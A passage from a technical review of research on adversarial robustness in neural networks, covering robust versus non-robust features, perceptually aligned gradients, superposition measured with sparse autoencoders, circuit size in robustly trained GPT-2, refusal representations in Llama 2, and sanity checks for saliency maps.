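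A single weak feature has the right sign only 62 per cent of the time. Averaging all hundred keeps the mean at 0.3 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√100 = 0.1. The mean is then three standard deviations above zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9 per cent of the time. A network trained only for accuracy will rely on this average more than on the strong feature.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6. Moving each weak feature against the label changes the mean of their average from 0.3 to −0.3, and the classifier is wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

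No classifier can be highly accurate on both ordinary and attacked cases. Suppose a case has the label +1 and its strong feature is correct. Once the attacker has shifted its weak features, it looks the same as an ordinary case with the label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so if it is right about the attacked case, it is wrong about the ordinary one. Cases with a correct strong feature make up 95 per cent of attacked cases, while cases with a wrong one make up only 5 per cent of ordinary cases. For each percentage point of ordinary accuracy it loses, the classifier can therefore gain at most 95/5 = 19 points under attack. A classifier that is right on 99 per cent of ordinary cases is right on at most 19 per cent of attacked ones, however much training data it has.

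Robust training resolves this conflict by favouring the strong feature. In a linear classifier, a weak feature with weight w adds 0.3w on average to the evidence for the right answer, but the attacker can remove 0.6w, so the best weight is zero. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation.

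They also measured the cost in accuracy for full networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Largest change per pixel | Robust network, ordinary photographs | Robust network, attacked | Standard network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

The standard network classified 92.2 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, almost 13 percentage points more than the network trained to resist changes of 8/255. But when the researchers had only a few handwritten digits to train on, robust training improved accuracy on ordinary digits.

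The accuracy losses on photographs are expected under the model, but they could have other causes. Mądry and colleagues had found that robust training needs larger networks, so a network that is too small might also show these losses.

### Editing the data instead of the training

If standard networks are fragile because the data contain useful but fragile features, removing those features from the data should make standard training produce robust networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this. They use "feature" more broadly than usual, for any function f that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network represents it. After scaling f to have mean 0 and variance 1, they call it useful if

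E[y · f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if

E[min over |δ| ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

where y is the label, +1 or −1. In the model above, the average of the weak features scores about 0.95 on the first measure and the strong feature 0.90. With shifts of up to 0.6, the average falls to −0.95 and the strong feature only to 0.30. The average is therefore a useful non-robust feature, and the strong feature is a robust one.

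Nobody can list such features for photographs, so the researchers used a robust network to select them. For each training image, they took a second training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the first in the network's last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Anything the robust network ignores should stay as it was in the random image, where it has no connection with the label. They also made a "non-robust" data set in the same way using a standard network. They then trained new networks on both sets by standard training and tested them on the original photographs. Here the limit applies to the straight-line distance between two images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

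| Training | Ordinary photographs | Attacked, limit 0.25 | Attacked, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on the robust data set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on the non-robust data set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5 to 48.2 per cent, so the fragility comes at least partly from the data. But the new network was still much less robust than the one that supplied the features.

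In another experiment, the researchers altered each photograph very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the altered photographs look wrongly labelled. When the new classes were chosen at random, a network trained on these photographs still classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

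They also used a fixed rule to label every image as the next class in the list. A network that learned only from the visible objects would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. Networks trained this way were right 43.7 per cent of the time, so they must have learned a good deal from the tiny alterations. This is the best evidence that standard networks can classify new photographs using patterns that people can't see.

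### Features, bugs or both

Several researchers published objections, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied to them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh pointed out that an attack can also slightly strengthen ordinary, visible features. For the data set with random labels, Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy to this leakage.

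The reply was that the fixed rule prevents this. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, so the shift creates a small correlation that a network can learn from. If the fixed rule swaps the cat and dog labels, the feature still points strongly to each image's old label, and a shift of 0.1 can't reverse that.

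Eric Wallace suggested that the second network might just be copying the first one's behavior. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it copies features, but argued that it would not have achieved good accuracy if those features were useless on real photographs.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attacks can also work without any useful features. He searched for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained from different starting weights. These attacks succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on the target network. On a newly trained network they succeeded only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the resulting network classified only 2.5 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. It had learned to label each visible object as the next class in the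 list.

Nakkiran also trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, but changes of 0.01 fooled the network on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all attacks exploit useful features, only that fixing the bugs won't remove the attacks that do.

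Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust data sets by four methods, which were using labels, matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy by that of training on ordinary photographs. The lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That limits what can be learned from them about photographs in general, but a classifier trained with labels may still depend on them, so an explanation of that classifier can't leave them out.

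In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often each kind of weakness occurs. For every network they attacked, they trained four more from different starting weights and checked how far the attack moved their combined output. A score of 1 means the output moved as much as it does between ordinary photographs of the two classes, so the attack has probably changed something that all the networks use. If the output barely moved, the attack probably exploits a quirk of one network.

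Of the attacks that fooled the standard network with changes of 3/255, 39.6 per cent scored below 0.1, but at 8/255 only 0.2 per cent did. Small attacks on the standard network therefore often rely on quirks, while larger ones almost always rely on shared features. For the robust network, the share of low scores was still 36.6 per cent at 8/255 and fell to 3.5 per cent at 32/255. Changing the shared features took an average of about 3/255 per pixel in the standard network and 13/255 in the robust one. This supports the view that robust training replaces fragile features with sturdier ones, provided that the features shared by networks with different starting weights come from the data.

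Crawford and colleagues also explain why training on the robust data set gives so little protection. When they repeated the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the network trained on robust data kept 42.2 per cent accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, where a robustly trained network kept 61.6 per cent. Most of the attacks that succeeded at 8/255 changed shared features, so the network had learned fragile features from data meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly built from many fragile ones, and that a network trained in the standard way can use the fragile parts separately. If they are right, the data alone don't determine which features a network will learn.

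### What the pictures show

In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, the standard networks' input gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would consider important. Gradients like the robust networks' are called perceptually aligned. To display the gradients, the team clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest, but did no smoothing. When they made much larger changes to the images, the versions produced using standard networks still looked like noisy copies of the originals, but those produced using robust networks took on visible traits of the new class and often passed for members of it.

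Kaur and colleagues asked whether the effect depends on training against attacks. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many copies of an image with random noise added. They trained the underlying network on noisy images, without an attacker. For randomly chosen photographs and target classes, changing the image to raise the target's score again produced recognisable traits of that class. The result tended to be a single coherent object when they used more noise and scattered pieces of one when they used less. Some images made from scratch were incoherent, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

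So an attacker isn't necessary for this clarity, but some of it may come from the averaging. Kaur and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step, and researchers had already used the same averaging to get clearer saliency maps from standard networks.

Robust and standard networks can also be compared by representation inversion, in which a program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a hidden layer has nearly the same activations as it has for a chosen photograph. If a layer recorded only the sum of two pixels, the pairs (3, 1) and (0, 4) would both give 4, and inversion could return either. An inverted image therefore shows what the layer preserves and what it discards. Ilyas and colleagues used inversion to make versions of their data sets from noise. The images from the robust network resembled the original photographs, but those from the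 standard network did not. Li and colleagues saw the same difference in a larger collection of photographs, Tiny-ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues also got recognisable images from robust networks in a 2019 paper on inversion, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*.

These comparisons all depend on people looking at pictures, but a test of shape and texture needs only the network's answers. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that standard networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, where a person would look at its outline. In the same year, Zhang and Zhu found in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* that robust networks rely more on shape. In one test, they cut each picture into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape but keeps most of the texture. This reduced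 the robust networks' accuracy more than the standard networks'. The result fits the idea that small changes to pixels can disrupt a fine texture more easily than a large outline.

### Why the gradients line up

A mathematical example from Ilyas and colleagues shows how robust training can turn a gradient towards the visible difference between two classes. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. Suppose the clouds are centred at (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3), with variance 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The best classifier divides each coordinate of the centre by the variance along that coordinate, so its input gradient points along (1, 30). This direction is almost entirely along the second coordinate, which has very little noise, although the classes differ mostly in the first.

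Robust training acts as if the variances were larger. For one strength of attack, the formula raises them from 1 and 0.01 to about 1.87 and 0.58, and the gradient then points along about (0.54, 0.52). Its angle to the line between the centres falls from 71 to 28 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues proved that robust training can reduce the largest angle that any placement of the centres could produce. The proof covers only these clouds, so it doesn't establish that the same happens in photographs.

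Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose a cause of meaningful-looking gradients that could apply to photographs. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images occupy a thin region among them, called a manifold. Some small changes to a photograph, such as slightly turning a dog's head, produce another natural image, but most lead off the manifold and add something like static. They argue that gradients look meaningful when a network is much less sensitive to changes that lead off the manifold than to changes along it.

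They proved that, for tiny changes, this is equivalent to the gradient lying mostly along the manifold. A small random change u to the input changes the output by about the gradient times u. When u is equally large in all directions, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the gradient has a component of 3 along the manifold and 4 off it, changes off the manifold account for 16/(9 + 16), or 64 per cent, of the network's sensitivity. If training reduces the 4 to 1, their share falls to 1/(9 + 1), or 10 per cent.

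Ordinary robust training doesn't distinguish between directions on and off the manifold, so we still need to explain why it would reduce the 4 before the 3. Srinivas and colleagues reason that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell natural images apart, but sensitivity off the manifold doesn't help it. A penalty on all sensitivity would therefore remove the useless part first. They describe this as an argument rather than a proof.

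Their experiments support it. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasingly strong robustness penalties and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. As the penalty grew, sensitivity to changes off the manifold fell, while sensitivity to changes along it stayed about the same. With still stronger penalties, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

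The researchers also compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, which indicate how to make an image more typical of the data. The similarity rose with robustness up to a moderate level and then declined, so more robustness doesn't always make gradients more meaningful. They measured similarity using the activations of another network that tends to agree with human judgement, so the measure is a substitute for asking people.

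In another test, the researchers added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits as a distraction. Both networks were less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much greater for the robust network. This is useful evidence because the researchers had chosen which part of the picture mattered.

### Training for meaningful gradients

If robustness produces meaningful gradients, perhaps meaningful gradients also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training classifiers on ordinary photographs with an extra term in the loss:

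classification loss + λ × sum over classes of (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the network's gradient for a class and a target direction, and λ sets how much the angle matters. The penalty is zero when the two directions match, because cos θ is then 1, and it rises to 1 when they are at right angles. It depends only on the gradient's direction, so training can't reduce it just by making the gradients small. Other researchers had suggested that small gradients would themselves make a network robust.

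The target directions can't come from a robust network, because the test would then be circular. Two simple choices are the direction from the photograph to the average image of the class and the direction from the photograph to the most similar photograph in that class. The researchers also obtained directions from a diffusion model.

The resulting networks were much more robust than standard ones and about as robust as networks trained against attacks. They did better than those networks when training data were scarce. Adding the same term to ordinary robust training improved resistance to attacks by up to about 5 percentage points.

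This is good evidence that the link runs both ways, at least for targets like these, but it doesn't show that meaningful-looking gradients themselves make a network robust. The target directions contain little noise, so training towards them may reduce sensitivity off the manifold, which could produce both the robustness and the gradients' appearance. Training towards smooth but meaningless directions would help separate the two explanations.

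### Attractive pictures and accurate explanations

A noisy gradient can be an accurate account of a standard network. If the network responds to faint patterns spread over the whole image, a clean outline of a dog would be easier to understand but wrong. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They expect progress to require changing how networks are trained. Robust training may produce a network that is easier to explain, but the explanation won't apply to the standard network, which is more accurate on ordinary photographs and may be the one in use.

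Even a robust network's gradient supports only limited conclusions. If an edge stands out in the gradient map, small changes there affect the output, but the map doesn't show whether the network recognised an ear or just a contrast between light and dark. Srinivas and colleagues add that some data sets have no irrelevant part. In plain pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the whole digit matters, so even the best possible classifier's gradient can't pick out a few important pixels. They also note that judging methods by how their maps look has favoured some methods that produce striking pictures regardless of what the network does.

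Kim, Seo and Jeon looked for a more objective measure in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019). One test removes the pixels that a saliency map marks as important and retrains the network. If accuracy drops sharply, those pixels held information that was hard to replace. Robust training made the gradients more meaningful by quantitative tests of this kind, but networks with better gradients tended to be less accurate. Because retraining creates a new network, the test measures how informative the pixels are and only indirectly whether the original network used them.

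Feather and colleagues (2023) tested people's perception with model metamers, which are images that look different from a natural image but produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of a network. The activations in later layers are then nearly the same too, so a person whose visual system responded to the same features as the network should recognise both images. People often couldn't recognise metamers made from the late layers of standard networks. Robust training made the metamers easier to recognise, but didn't make them fully recognisable. Other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people couldn't, which suggests that much of a network's insensitivity to image changes is specific to that network.

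## How robust training changes the features inside

Robust training changes which patterns in an image affect a network's answer, and it may also change how the network stores its features. Superposition, in which features overlap, would make a network hard to interpret. It could also make the network easy to fool, because an attacker could disturb one feature by changing others that overlap with it. If so, training against attacks should reduce the overlap and make the network easier to explain. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 that test this prediction disagree about how generally it holds.

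### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane of possible activations, at 120 degrees to the other two:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's activations are a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the products. The same calculation on two feature directions gives the interference between them. For v₁ and v₂ it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other pairs give the same number. The readout of the first feature is therefore

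a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the next layer recovers the features exactly. Someone looking at single neurons does worse, because the first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them.

Suppose the network detects the first feature only if its readout is above 0.95, and an attacker can raise any feature by up to 0.1. Raising the second and third features lowers the first readout to 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the network misses the first feature even though it is fully present. If the layer had three neurons and stored the features at right angles, the same attack would leave that readout at 1. The damage grows when a feature overlaps with many others. If 50 features each have an interference of −0.1 with it, raising them all by 0.1 lowers its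 readout by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely contain so many of these 50 features at once, so ordinary training does little to discourage the overlap.

Attacks on small networks do work this way. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. The networks had to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The researchers used the interference between the class directions to calculate the most damaging change to the input. Attacks found by an ordinary search pointed in almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0). When the layer had one dimension for each class, all 1,000 attacks failed.

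The match was looser in image classifiers. The researchers put a narrow layer just before the output of networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. An attack that turns a truck into a car also shifts the scores of the other eight classes, and interference should predict these side effects. When the narrow layer had two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. When it had ten, the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

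This account also complicates the idea that some features are fragile in themselves. The same feature would be robust if a network stored it at right angles to everything that matters for the answer, and fragile if the network let it overlap. Its fragility would then depend on the network as well as on the data.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a small artificial network, researchers can choose the features and read their directions from the weights. For a real network nobody has a list of the features, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a simple version. Its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of numbers z, the sparse code:

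z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each entry in the code has its own direction in the space of activations, and the collection of directions is the dictionary. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each direction by its entry and adding up the results:

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts W, b and the dictionary to lower

|x − x′|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries to zero and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use a little of every direction for every input, and the code would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries, which lets researchers compare two networks at equal sparsity.

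For the layer with three features at 120 degrees, a good dictionary is v₁, v₂ and v₃. Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, with b = 0. When only the second feature is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87) and the code is (0, 1, 0). The code has one active entry where the layer had two active neurons, and the reconstruction is perfect. When the first and second features are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The reconstructed activations are half as large as they should be, and the reconstruction error is 0.25. Features at right angles would give no error in either case.

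If a sparse autoencoder has a lower reconstruction error at equal sparsity, the features may overlap less, fewer of them may be present at once, or the activations may simply vary less. For example, an autoencoder could perfectly reconstruct a layer that had the same activations for every input, although that layer would carry no information. Sparse autoencoders also find plausible-looking features in networks with random weights, so the features they find need to be tested in other ways.

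### Fewer features in toy models

The best support for the prediction that robust training reduces overlap comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained such models to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them a network stores. To measure superposition, Gorton and Lewis summed the squares of the weights and divided by the number of neurons. Each stored feature adds about 1 to the sum, so a network that stores 60 features in 20 neurons scores about 3. A score above 1 means that features overlap.

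In toy models, the overlap between features affects robustness, and robust training reduces the overlap. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, with features that were present between 10 and 100 per cent of the time. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack, but vulnerability dropped in a range where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, which probably gives an attacker less overlap to exploit. They also trained networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These robust networks stored fewer features per neuron than standard networks whose features were equally rare. In two networks they compared in detail, the average interference in the standard one was about twice that in the robust one.

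Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features the robust networks give up. The study used the same kind of toy model but planted 30 strong features, with values of up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values of up to 0.2. The weak ones stood for non-robust features. Robust training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity, while standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

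The result is clear, but the experiment's design made it likely. The attacker could change each input by a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 or more with these settings. That is over four times the largest value of a weak feature, so an attack could erase such a feature or fake its presence. Dropping weak features also adds little error, because the squared error from missing one is about 900 times smaller than from missing a strong one. The non-robust features in photographs are a harder case, since they help a classifier a great deal until someone attacks it. Elimadi describes the planted features as an approximation. The study also left out features so common that both networks drop most of them, and features so rare that both keep them all.

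### Fewer or more in image classifiers

Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robust training changes it. They used ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of four strengths, including zero, and trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations. At each of three sparsity levels, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction errors on the more robust networks.

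They also counted how many dictionary entries were active under attack. In the last of the network's four stages, a multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the idea that attacks push on many overlapping features at once. But the autoencoder had learned to describe ordinary activations, and it might need more entries for any unusual ones.

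Bereska and colleagues measured superposition differently and got a mixed result. They took each dictionary entry's share p of the total activity in the code, and calculated

F = exp(−sum of p log p)

They call F the number of effective features. Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 70 per cent of the activity and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, so a layer with two neurons and four equally active features scores 2. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values that the researchers could calculate from the weights.

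The researchers then trained image classifiers against attacks of increasing strength. In networks that had to tell only two classes apart, the number of effective features rose, at most to about double. With ten classes it fell by up to 60 per cent, with the largest drops in the early layers. The change also depended on network size. Networks with a single layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of small photographs, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while some late layers grew to as many as four times their original number. When the researchers cut that network's width to a quarter, the growth in the late layers disappeared.

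Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one with little spare capacity has to drop some. This could reconcile their findings with those of Gorton and Lewis, because a ResNet18 would have much less spare capacity on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. But the two teams used different measures, and no one has yet applied both to the same networks. Some results also don't fit the explanation. With three classes, for example, training against moderate attacks increased the number of features, and training against stronger ones reduced it.

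The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. If the sparsity penalty is weak, F keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger, because the autoencoder splits single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings, and treating F as a measure of complexity rather than a literal count of features.

### How many connections a circuit needs

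A network with fewer features might still combine them in a complicated way. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested whether simpler features come with smaller circuits. A circuit's size depends on how much of a behaviour it has to reproduce.

The study started from GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million weights. One copy was given further ordinary training on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Six others were trained on the same text in the same order, while an attacker altered the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The study mainly compares the ordinary copy with the most robust one. As in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the task was to name the person who receives something. All seven copies got at least 99.4 per cent of the names right.

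The robust network appeared simpler when analysed with a sparse autoencoder. With an average of 32 active dictionary entries per token, the reconstruction error was 2.7 per cent lower than for the standard network. The number of entries active at the important words was also lower, at 1,196 compared with 1,612 for the standard network.

To find the circuits, the study treated the model as 156 components joined by 32,491 connections. A method based on gradients ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the answer. The program kept the top k connections as they were and replaced the signals on all the others with those from a prompt in which the two names had changed places. Faithfulness is then

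(circuit's score − score with every signal replaced) / (full model's score − score with every signal replaced)

where the score measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. If the full model scores 4, the model with every signal replaced scores −4, and the circuit scores 3.2, faithfulness is 7.2/8, or 90 per cent. The two networks gave these results:

| Connections kept | Standard network | Robust network |
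|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

At a threshold of 70 per cent, the standard network needs 512 connections and the robust one 1,000. At 85 per cent both need 1,000. At 90 per cent the standard network needs 4,000 and the robust one 1,000, and at 95 per cent they need 16,000 and 2,000. Robust training therefore gives no clear advantage for a rough explanation of the behaviour, but it gives a much smaller circuit when the explanation has to be more complete. The standard network seems to rely more than the robust one on thousands of weak connections to produce the last tenth of its behaviour.

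The eightfold gap in circuit size at 95 per cent faithfulness overstates the difference between the networks. The standard network's faithfulness rises by only 4 points between 1,000 and 8,000 connections, so a small change in the threshold can greatly change the size of the circuit needed. The two networks differ by 8 points at 2,000 connections but by only 2 at 4,000. The robust network also reaches 97 per cent at 2,000 connections, then falls to 92 per cent at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95 per cent as connections were added, the robust network would need 8,000, half as many as the standard one.

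The direction of the result at high thresholds is better supported, because the other robust copies also reached 90 and 95 per cent with fewer connections than the standard network, as did a robust network in a second pair trained on different text. The standard network's lead at 70 per cent is less certain, because the robust network led in the second pair. Elimadi ran the circuit search once per network, on one set of 200 prompts, and did not measure how much results vary between standard networks trained with different random seeds. The search may also miss the smallest possible circuit, which would be hard to find for the reasons Adolfi and colleagues gave.

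These experiments also show why reconstruction error is an indirect measure. Across the seven copies, robust training generally lowered the number of active dictionary entries, but six copies needed 1,000 connections to reach 85 per cent and the other needed 2,000. The autoencoder results did not predict circuit size at that threshold. Robust training also concentrated the activations in fewer directions, which Elimadi measured without an autoencoder. That alone could make the activations easier to reconstruct without reducing overlap. In Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers, a training penalty that squeezed the activations into fewer dimensions made interference a better predictor of the attacks, so a lower reconstruction error could go with more overlap.

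### Similarity between robust networks

Explaining a network takes a lot of work, so it would help if the results carried over to other networks. Jones, Springer and colleagues at Los Alamos found in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (2022) that robust networks of different designs resemble each other more than standard ones do.

Comparing two networks' activations on ordinary photographs can exaggerate their similarity. If one recognises dogs by their ears and the other by their fur, they respond to the same photographs because dogs have both. Jones and colleagues therefore used representation inversion, starting from a picture of another class instead of noise. An image inverted from the first network's activations for a dog should contain ears but no fur, so the second network will respond differently to it. On ordinary photographs, the average similarity between network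 designs was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, a summary by one of the researchers. On inverted images, it was much lower but rose as the networks became more robust.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports this with a different measure of whether input changes that don't affect one network also don't affect another. After robust training on small photographs, four networks from two families were unaffected by much the same changes.

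The similarity between robust networks has limits. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and three data sets. Robust networks were more alike on inverted images for all three data sets, but on ordinary photographs this held consistently only for ImageNet. The networks' classifications of ordinary photographs also agreed less often as robustness increased. The cause seems to be the last layer, which turns the final activations into a class. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, the networks' classifications agreed more often than before, even though they became less accurate. An explanation of how one robust network represents images may therefore apply to another even if an explanation of its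 classifications does not.

### Refusal in a language model

There is less evidence about how robust training changes the features inside language models. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. The first was the released model. The second was trained further while an attacker altered the numbers that represent the words of a prompt. The third was trained further while an attacker altered activations in the fourth layer, a method called latent adversarial training.

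The researchers gave each version 100 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then looked for the directions that account for most of these differences. In the version with latent adversarial training, the first two directions accounted for about 74 per cent, compared with 54 per cent in the released model and 49 per cent in the version trained with altered word representations. Most of that gap came from the second direction, which accounted for 20 per cent in the latent version and about 5 per cent in the other two. The effect of adversarial training on a model's internal representations thus seems to depend on where in the model the attack is applied.

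The study covers one model, with one trained version of each kind. The paired requests also differ in topic, so some of the 74 per cent may have nothing to do with refusal. A request for hacking software and one for health tips would produce different activations even in a model that never refused anything. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found in three newer models that training without an attacker can also change how a model computes refusal.

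### Easier to explain, or less to explain

A network may become simpler because it organises the same information better, or because it holds less of it. Some of the change is clearly loss. The robust toy models stored fewer features, and robust image classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. The most robust copy of GPT-2 Small remained good at supplying names, but scored only 0.44 at choosing a year later than a given one, compared with 0.67 for the standard copy (the maximum is 1). Jones and colleagues also found that the overlap between robust and standard networks is asymmetric, as one would expect if standard networks use most of the features that robust ones use, along with many others.

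On the name task, the two copies of GPT-2 Small were equally accurate, but a nearly complete account of the robust one needed fewer connections, so lost accuracy doesn't explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that robust training can make a behaviour easier to explain without weakening it, but it comes from one task in one small model. Robust training doesn't always leave less to explain, since Bereska and colleagues' larger networks gained effective features on easy tasks. The evidence that overlap between features causes vulnerability, and that robust training removes the fragile features in particular, comes mainly from toy models.

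A fairer comparison would first weaken the standard network, for example by stopping its training early, until it made as many mistakes on ordinary inputs as the robust one. If the weakened network had equally low reconstruction errors and equally small circuits, the robust network's simplicity would come from having learned less. Even if the robust network were still simpler, someone would have to work out what the connections in its circuits do together. A circuit with about 3 per cent of GPT-2 Small's connections has 1,000 of them.

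## Tests in which the right answer is known

Much of the evidence on how robust and standard networks differ comes from saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, so it matters how reliable those tools are. Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary trained network, so researchers can test an explanation method only when they know the right answer in advance. They can apply it to a network with random weights, where it should reveal no learned features, or they can plant a feature or a flaw and see whether the method finds it.

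### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what image classifiers have learned. They replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on until no trained weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet. After each step they made a new saliency map for the same image and compared it with the original. A map that depends on what the network learned has to change as the trained weights are replaced.

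The plain input gradient changed, and so did GradCAM, a coarser map based on the slopes at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes the input gradient but sets negative slopes to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps, however, looked almost the same even when every weight in the network was random.

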